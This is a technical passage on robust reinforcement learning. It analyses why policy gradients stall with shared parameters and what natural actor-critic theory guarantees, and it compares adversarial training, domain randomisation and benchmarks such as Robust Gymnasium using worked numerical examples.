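Even an exact critic does not guarantee a good policy if each policy parameter affects many states at once. The proofs of gradient dominance depend on descent being able to change the action in one state without affecting the others, which is possible with a tabular policy but not with a neural network.

### One parameter for two states

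The problem already appears without an adversary. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, use an example by Bhandari and Russo with a left state and a right state. In each state the policy can go left or right. Staying in the left state costs 1, staying in the right state costs nothing, and changing state costs 2. The discount factor is 0.8, and the system starts on the left with probability 0.6. The policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of going right, which applies in both states. Its expected cost works out as

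J(θ) = 5.4 + 7.8θ − 12θ².

The always-right policy has a cost of 1.2, and the always-left policy has a cost of 5.4. But the cost rises between θ = 0 and θ = 0.325, so gradient descent that starts below 0.325 ends at the always-left policy, θ = 0.

The slope of 7.8 at θ = 0 combines two effects. In the left state, going right once and then returning adds 1.8 to the total cost compared with staying. In the right state, going right once lowers the total cost by 1.2. The always-left policy makes 4.6 discounted visits to the left state and 0.4 to the right one, so the slope is 4.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 7.8. A policy table could change the action in the right state without changing it in the left state. Once the policy stays in the right state, moving there from the left has a total cost of 2, compared with 5 for staying left, so descent would make that change too.

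DeWeese and Qu call the policy gradient myopic. Near θ = 0, a run that goes right m times has probability of order θᵐ, so only runs with a single move to the right affect the slope. From the left state, the benefit of going right appears only after at least two such moves. Their k-step policy gradient treats the policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies. It draws one, follows it for k steps, then draws again. In the example, the slope at the always-left policy falls from 7.8 at k = 1 to 1.13 at k = 2 and −1.05 at k = 3, so descent escapes that policy when k is 3 or more.

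DeWeese and Qu prove that at any stationary point of the k-step objective, the average cost of a policy drawn from the learned distribution is within 8γᵏc_max/(1−γ) of the cost of the best deterministic policy in the class, where c_max is the largest cost of a single step. Here the bound is 80 × 0.8ᵏ, which rules out the always-left policy only when k is at least 14. The guarantee also requires a distribution over every deterministic policy in the class. If the policies choose between two actions for each of 20 possible observations, the class already contains over a million deterministic policies.

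The theorem does not cover robust problems, where the best policy may have to randomise. In the V-shaped example, both deterministic policies have a worst-case cost of 4.74, while an even mix of the two has 2.37. A guarantee relative to the best deterministic policy would therefore allow a worst-case cost of twice the minimum.

### What the adversary adds

An adversary can create new traps for a restricted policy. Suppose an R-contamination adversary with R = 0.3 acts on the system with the left and right states. The robust cost becomes

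J(θ) = 1.4 − 0.2θ + 2.8(1−θ)(1+3θ) + 1.2 · max(1+θ, 2−2θ).

The maximum has a kink at θ = 1/3. Below that value, the right state has the higher cost, so the adversary sends the system there. Above it, the adversary chooses the left state.

| θ | Cost without an adversary | Cost with R = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 6.60 |
| 0.18 | 6.42 | 6.87 |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.39 | 6.62 | 6.70 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 3.60 |

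At θ = 1/3 the two states are equally costly, so the adversary's choice makes no difference. Any small change in θ makes one state worse than the other, and the adversary exploits the difference. The slope of the cost is −2.6 just below 1/3 and +1.0 just above, so θ = 1/3 is a local minimum, but its cost is almost twice the lowest achievable. Contamination sets are sa-rectangular, so a tabular policy would have no such local minimum. It occurs here only because the policy has a shared parameter and the cost has a kink at θ = 1/3.

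The adversary also changes how often the policy visits each state. In the nominal model, the always-left policy soon settles in the left state, but the adversary sends it to the right state in three steps out of ten. An actor trained on nominal samples would therefore give the right state almost no weight. This does little harm when the policy is a table and mirror descent updates each state separately. When the states share parameters, however, the weighting determines which state's errors training leaves uncorrected.

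### What natural actor-critic theory guarantees

Zhou and colleagues analyse an actor that approximates the policy as well as the values. Their main result covers log-linear policies, which are softmax policies with scores θ·φ(s,a), where φ is a list of features. Each policy update has three steps:

1. Use robust TD to fit a linear value function V_w to nominal samples.
2. Compute the robust target c + γσ(V_w) for each sampled state and action, and fit these targets with a linear function u·φ(s,a).
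3. Replace θ by θ − ηu, where η is the step size.

The last step is policy mirror descent with the KL divergence, except that the fitted function u·φ replaces the exact robust Q-function. The expected error of the fitted function, averaged over the states and actions that matter for the update, is at most

√|A| · [ ξe_Q + ξβe_V + ξβb_V/(1−β) + b_Q ].

The sampling errors, e_V for the critic and e_Q for the regression in step 2, shrink as one over the square root of the number of samples. The approximation errors b_V and b_Q measure how badly the features fit the robust value function and the robust Q-function, and they remain even with unlimited data. As before, β is the critic's contraction factor.

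The coverage constant ξ accounts for the mismatch between sampled and visited states. Zhou and colleagues define it by calculating the size of each function u·φ in two ways. The first averages over the states and actions in nominal runs, and the second averages over the states visited under a worst kernel, with all actions equally likely. ξ is the largest factor by which the size of any u·φ can grow from the first calculation to the second. If a state takes up 0.1% of the nominal run but 10% of the run under the worst kernel, that state alone can make ξ as large as 10.

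When step sizes grow geometrically, the optimisation error falls exponentially with the number of policy updates, and Zhou and colleagues report a sample complexity of order ε⁻², apart from the approximation errors. The sample complexity is of order ε⁻³ with constant step sizes, which they say work better in practice, and of order ε⁻⁴ for policies whose scores are general differentiable functions, such as neural networks.

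These rates leave out large constants. With four actions, ξ = 10, β = 0.95 and both approximation errors equal to 0.01, the error in the Q-values can reach 3.8 even with unlimited data. The bound on how much one update can worsen the policy is twice this error divided by 1−γ. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 76, although the actual loss cannot exceed 10. Keeping the bound below 1 would require features accurate to about 0.0001.

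ξ may also be unbounded. It is defined as the largest value over all policies in the class, and a policy that rarely takes some action provides little data about that action. In the tabular case with two actions, a policy that takes one of them with probability 0.0001 makes ξ at least 70. As training approaches a deterministic policy, which is optimal for sa-rectangular sets, ξ grows without limit. Shared features can prevent this if the actions preferred in different states together use every feature, but the designer has to check this.

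The training data can also miss a serious error that b_Q counts. In the example with the left and right states, the policy has one feature, equal to 1 for going right and 0 for going left. For the always-left policy with R = 0.3, going right raises the robust cost by 1.56 in the left state and lowers it by 1.44 in the right state. A regression on nominal samples would fit the left state perfectly and be wrong by 3 in the right one. Zhou and colleagues' definition of b_Q includes this error because it averages over visits under the worst kernel, but an engineer could not estimate b_Q from the regression's residuals, which come only from the nominal samples.

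Part of this difficulty exists without an adversary. In *Improving Sample Complexity Bounds for (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), the bound for ordinary natural actor-critic multiplies the actor's approximation error by a factor that grows with the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visits and the starting policy's. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) remove the critic's approximation error from such bounds by using the gradients of the log action probabilities as the critic's features. The part of the Q-function that these features miss is then uncorrelated with them, so it has no effect on the policy gradient. This requires the regression and the gradient to average over the same visits. In the robust problem, the regression averages over visits under the nominal kernel,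 while the gradient averages over visits under the worst kernel, so the missed part can affect the gradient.

The theory is less complete for neural policies. Wang, Xu and colleagues say their double loop allows Gaussian and neural policies, but they state global guarantees only for direct and softmax policies, and those guarantees have the errors described earlier. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* goes further. It pairs a neural critic with a diffusion actor, a network that generates an action by removing noise in small steps. Its bound applies to the final policy, whereas many earlier results cover only the best or average policy of a run. The proof assumes suitably regular dynamics and networks large enough for the amount of data.

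### A weak opponent makes a policy look robust

When the adversary is also a neural network, its training may stop at a poor local maximum. The policy's expected cost against it is then only a lower bound on the worst-case cost, so a weak adversary can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the V-shaped example, the policies x = 0 and x = 1/2 have costs of 0 and 2.37 against an adversary stuck at p = 1, but their worst-case costs are 4.74 and 2.37.

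The adversary that trained alongside a policy is a particularly poor test of its robustness, because the policy has adapted to that adversary's behaviour. In the earlier linear-quadratic example, the retrained controller had a cost of 1.618 against its training adversary, but a newly optimised adversary could make the cost grow without bound.

A better test is to freeze the policy and train new adversaries from scratch, with several random starts and more than one search method. Random starts help because separate searches may end at different local maxima. In the earlier example, gradient ascent went to the wrong end if it started below p = 0.47, so a single uniform random start fails 47% of the time, but five independent starts all fail about 2% of the time. If more search steps keep raising the cost, the adversary has not finished training. Testers also have to apply the same searches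 to every policy they compare, or a policy may look the most robust because its adversary was the weakest.

Random variation can instead make the test overestimate the worst-case cost, just as a maximum over states picks out a critic's overestimates. With 100 models that have the same true cost and a standard error of 0.1 for each estimate, the highest estimate is about 0.25 too high on average. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the worst model from one set of runs and measuring its cost on another.

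When only a few physical parameters are uncertain, testers can evaluate a policy on a grid of parameter values. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) runs each final policy under every transition model on a uniform grid. With ten values per parameter, three parameters require 1,000 models and ten require ten billion. The parameters also stay constant during each run, so the test misses adversaries that change friction or wind partway through, and a good result doesn't bound the policy's worst-case performance under a rectangular set.

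IWOCS, the method in this paper, keeps the adversary separate during training too. It searches for the worst transition model for the current policy and solves a sequence of ordinary reinforcement learning problems, each with a fixed model. The standard version searches with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples candidates and moves towards the best ones. A variant searches a grid instead, to check whether CMA-ES finds bad enough models. The grid variant's normalised worst-case score was on average 2.04 times that of M2TD3, a leading earlier method, but IWOCS did poorly on Ant, a four-legged robot. Since the variant trained and tested on grids over the same parameters, training and testing could both miss a bad model between grid points.

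### Five ways to train against an adversary

Most deep robust methods were tested in MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include a hopping leg and a running half-cheetah. The methods differ mainly in what the adversary controls.

In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), Pinto and colleagues (2017) train a second network to apply destabilising forces to the robot. The policy and the adversary take turns learning while the other is held fixed. The limits on the forces define the uncertainty set, so the method covers only errors that such forces can reproduce. Tanabe and colleagues adapt the approach in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), where the adversary chooses physical parameters based on the current state. They warn that RARL will be unstable because each player learns while its opponent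 keeps changing, the same difficulty that makes descent-ascent cycle.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) lets the adversary interfere with the actions instead. In one version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability α. In another, the robot carries out the weighted average (1−α)a + αā of the policy's action a and the adversary's action ā. Replacement resembles contamination but is much milder, because the adversary can only use transitions that some action already allows. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, replacement with α = 0.1 raises the all-safe policy's cost from 0.5 to 0.62, whereas contamination with R = 0.1 raises it to 1.355. For policy tables, the replacement version satisfies the robust-Q condition, because the worst replacement in a state is the same whatever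 action the policy chose. The averaging version may not satisfy it, because the worst ā can depend on a.

Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020) apply Langevin dynamics to this action-based game, adding random noise to the gradient updates of both networks. They aim to sample from a distribution over strategies for each player instead of settling on a single pair. In principle, this suits games whose solution requires randomisation. The earlier guarantee for Langevin search does not apply here, because it covered only a fixed policy and required a number of steps that grew exponentially with a power of the number of parameters, which exceeds 4,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 64 units.

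Tanabe and colleagues' method, M2TD3, searches directly for the physical parameters that are worst for the policy. It builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions that trains two critics to limit errors in the value estimates. In M2TD3 the critic also takes the physical parameters as input, so the adversary can use the critic's gradient to move them in the direction that hurts the policy most. The policy and the parameters change together. A softer variant trades some worst-case performance for better average performance. To compare the training methods fairly, Tanabe and colleagues also reimplemented RARL with DDPG, an algorithm closely related to TD3. They ran ten trials per approach.

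Gadot and colleagues (2024) use resampling instead of a trained adversary network. Their method draws several next states from the nominal simulator and picks one, favouring those with worse estimated values. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the selected transitions. If the probability of picking a state is proportional to exp(V(s′)/λ), the procedure approximates the KL worst kernel. In the earlier example with three next states and λ = 3.42, the exact worst kernel has an expected next value of 0.818. Resampling gives 0.62 with two draws and about 0.77 with ten, so too few draws make the adversary weaker than intended. In a deterministic simulator all the draws are identical, so the method has no effect unless the designer adds noise.

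A network can also replace a single step of the robust Bellman equation. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an adversary that may move the system to a neighbouring state. Finding the worst neighbour is difficult when there are many states, so a second agent, called the "pessimistic agent", starts from the same state as the policy and learns to maximise the cost. If this agent finds a neighbour less costly than the worst one, the critic's target is too low.

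### A penalty that cancels out

Zhou and colleagues tested neural versions of their method built on PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the action probabilities. They trained the policies in the nominal MuJoCo model and then changed one physical parameter at a time, for instance raising the stiffness of the hopper's leg joint from 0 to 50 or cutting the range of the half-cheetah's back actuator from 1 to 0.3. On average over 30 runs, the robust versions lost reward much more slowly than PPO as the changes grew. In the nominal model, the double-sampling version earned slightly less reward than PPO, while the version with the IPM penalty did about as well as PPO or better.

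The IPM result is hard to attribute to an adversary, by an argument that is not in the paper. The critic's target is c + γV_w(s′) + γδ‖w̃‖, and the last term is the same for every state and action. Let V₀ be the value function that an ordinary linear critic would learn. Since one feature is constant, the robust critic can learn exactly

V₀(s) + γδ‖w̃‖/(1−γ).

The penalty adds the same amount to every state's value. The actor's updates depend only on differences between action values, so the penalty cancels and the updates are the same as in ordinary actor-critic.

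This changes little with a neural critic. In the published algorithm, the penalty uses the previous critic's weights, so it stays fixed while the new critic trains and does not push the new weights towards zero. The penalty can still matter when an episode ends early, because the final step has no next value and no penalty. But Zhou and colleagues used δ = 0.00001, so even a weight vector with norm 20 would contribute only 0.0002 per step. They suggest that regularising the network may have improved training, but the penalty as written does not regularise it. The reward curves therefore need another explanation, such as an implementation detail or variation between training runs.

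In constrained problems the penalty does have an effect. The algorithm compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit, so adding a constant penalty to the estimate effectively makes the limit stricter and gives the policy a safety margin. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* reports that its neural method, which uses this penalty, performed significantly better and took less time than a neural adaptation of the earlier bisection method.

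The double-sampling version has a more plausible mechanism. Its penalty, δ|V(s′₁) − V(s′₂)|, depends on the state and action, so it steers the policy away from situations where small disturbances have large effects. Zhou and colleagues added random actuator noise of up to 0.005 in either direction, because the two samples would otherwise be identical. The uncertainty set used in training contains only reweightings of those noisy outcomes, so it excludes the altered test models, such as one with a stiffer joint. The tests provide some evidence that the method generalises, but they don't check its worst-case guarantee.

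Zhou and colleagues also compared the robust method with soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary algorithm that rewards the policy for randomness. On the hopper, SAC's reward fell about as slowly as the robust method's when gravity changed, but faster when the leg joint stiffened, so a robustness ranking from one kind of change may not hold for another.

### Domain randomisation as a baseline

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many simulated models and minimises its average cost. It needs no adversary, so it avoids the kinks and the cycling of descent-ascent. A policy with a low average cost may still have a high cost on one model. If training covers m equally likely models, the only general guarantee is that the worst-case cost over them is at most m times the average. In the V-shaped example with p uniform between 0 and 1, every policy has an average cost of 2.37, so randomised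 training does not favour x = 1/2 over x = 0, although the worst-case cost of x = 0 is twice as high.

Memory can make randomisation much more effective. If p is either 0 or 1 and the policy has memory, as in the earlier comparison, minimising the average cost guarantees a worst-case cost of at most 0.9, compared with 2.37 for the best memoryless policy.

Results from 2024 and earlier are mixed. *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite built on MuJoCo, compared TD3, domain randomisation, RARL, M2TD3 and the action-averaging method. Domain randomisation, RARL and M2TD3 all had better worst-case scores than TD3, but domain randomisation beat RARL in the worst case on every task except half-cheetah, hopper and walker. M2TD3 also had a better average score than TD3, even though it trains for the worst case. *RRLS* suggests that some environments may not need a conservative value function, in which case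 an adversary would add little.

Domain randomisation did much worse in Zhou and colleagues' navigation task for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They trained the double-sampling policy with steering noise between −0.5 and 0.5, then tested it with noise between 1 and 1.5, which always pushes the robot in the same direction. They trained the IPM policy without noise.

| Training method | Reached the target, double-sampling comparison | Reached the target, IPM comparison |
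|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' robust method | 100% | 100% |
| Random action noise | 67.5% | 13% |
| Domain randomisation | 9% | 2% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% |

The gaps are large, but the test used one task and one kind of disturbance. Domain randomisation prepares a policy only for variations that resemble its training models, so its result depends on which parameters the designer randomised and how widely. A fair comparison would give every method the same range of models, then search that range for the model on which each policy performs worst.

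### Robust Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent and most comprehensive of these benchmarks. It includes more than 60 tasks from eleven families, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of cooperating agents. A user can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and the environment can also change through shifts in the robot's dynamics or surroundings. They can affect both training and testing, or testing only.

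In Gu and colleagues' half-cheetah tests, ordinary algorithms lost performance quickly when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 affected observations or actions. They lost more when the noise appeared only in testing. Training with random action noise is a simple form of domain randomisation, so this comparison supports randomising when the test disturbances are known in advance.

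OMPO, a robust method designed for changing dynamics, did significantly worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on the hopper when its torso and foot lengths varied. RSC was more stable than two other robust methods, ATLA and DBC, on two robot-arm tasks where several features of the scene, such as an object's position and colour, changed together. PCRPO did better with disturbances than without them in a walking task with safety limits. Gu and colleagues suggest that suitable disturbances during training may improve performance in general.

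They also used a large language model as an adversary. It receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false observation for the policy. On Ant, these attacks reduced PPO's reward more than uniform random noise in the same range did, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have made PPO look more robust than it was. The language model's attacks also give only a lower bound on the possible damage, since the model may not find the worst observation.

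*Robust Gymnasium* does not settle whether adversarial training beats domain randomisation, and does not list domain randomisation as a separate method among the algorithms it tests. Gu and colleagues usually measure performance in the original deployment environment and treat worst-case and average performance across changed environments as alternative metrics. Many of the disturbances also affect observations, which is a different problem from uncertain transitions.

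### Which proofs cover the tested versions

None of the convergence proofs covers a method in the neural-network form that researchers tested. Zhou and colleagues' theory comes closest, but its bound contains the square root of the number of actions, √|A|, which is infinite in MuJoCo because the actions are continuous.

| Method tested | Closest guarantee | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|
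| RARL | Two-timescale descent-ascent in finite games | Neural players, continuous actions, alternating training |
| Action replacement | Subgradient dominance for policy tables | Neural policy and adversary |
| Langevin training of both players | Langevin search for one policy's worst kernel | A changing policy, thousands of parameters |
| M2TD3 | None for the joint updates | The critic's errors, non-rectangular parameter sets |
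| Worst-kernel resampling | Exact KL worst kernel for a table | Finite draws, neural value estimates |
| Double sampling, Zhou and colleagues | Linear critic and log-linear actor with a small radius | Neural networks, continuous actions, the larger radius used in tests |
| Domain randomisation | Convergence to a stationary point of the average cost | Poor stationary points, the worst case |
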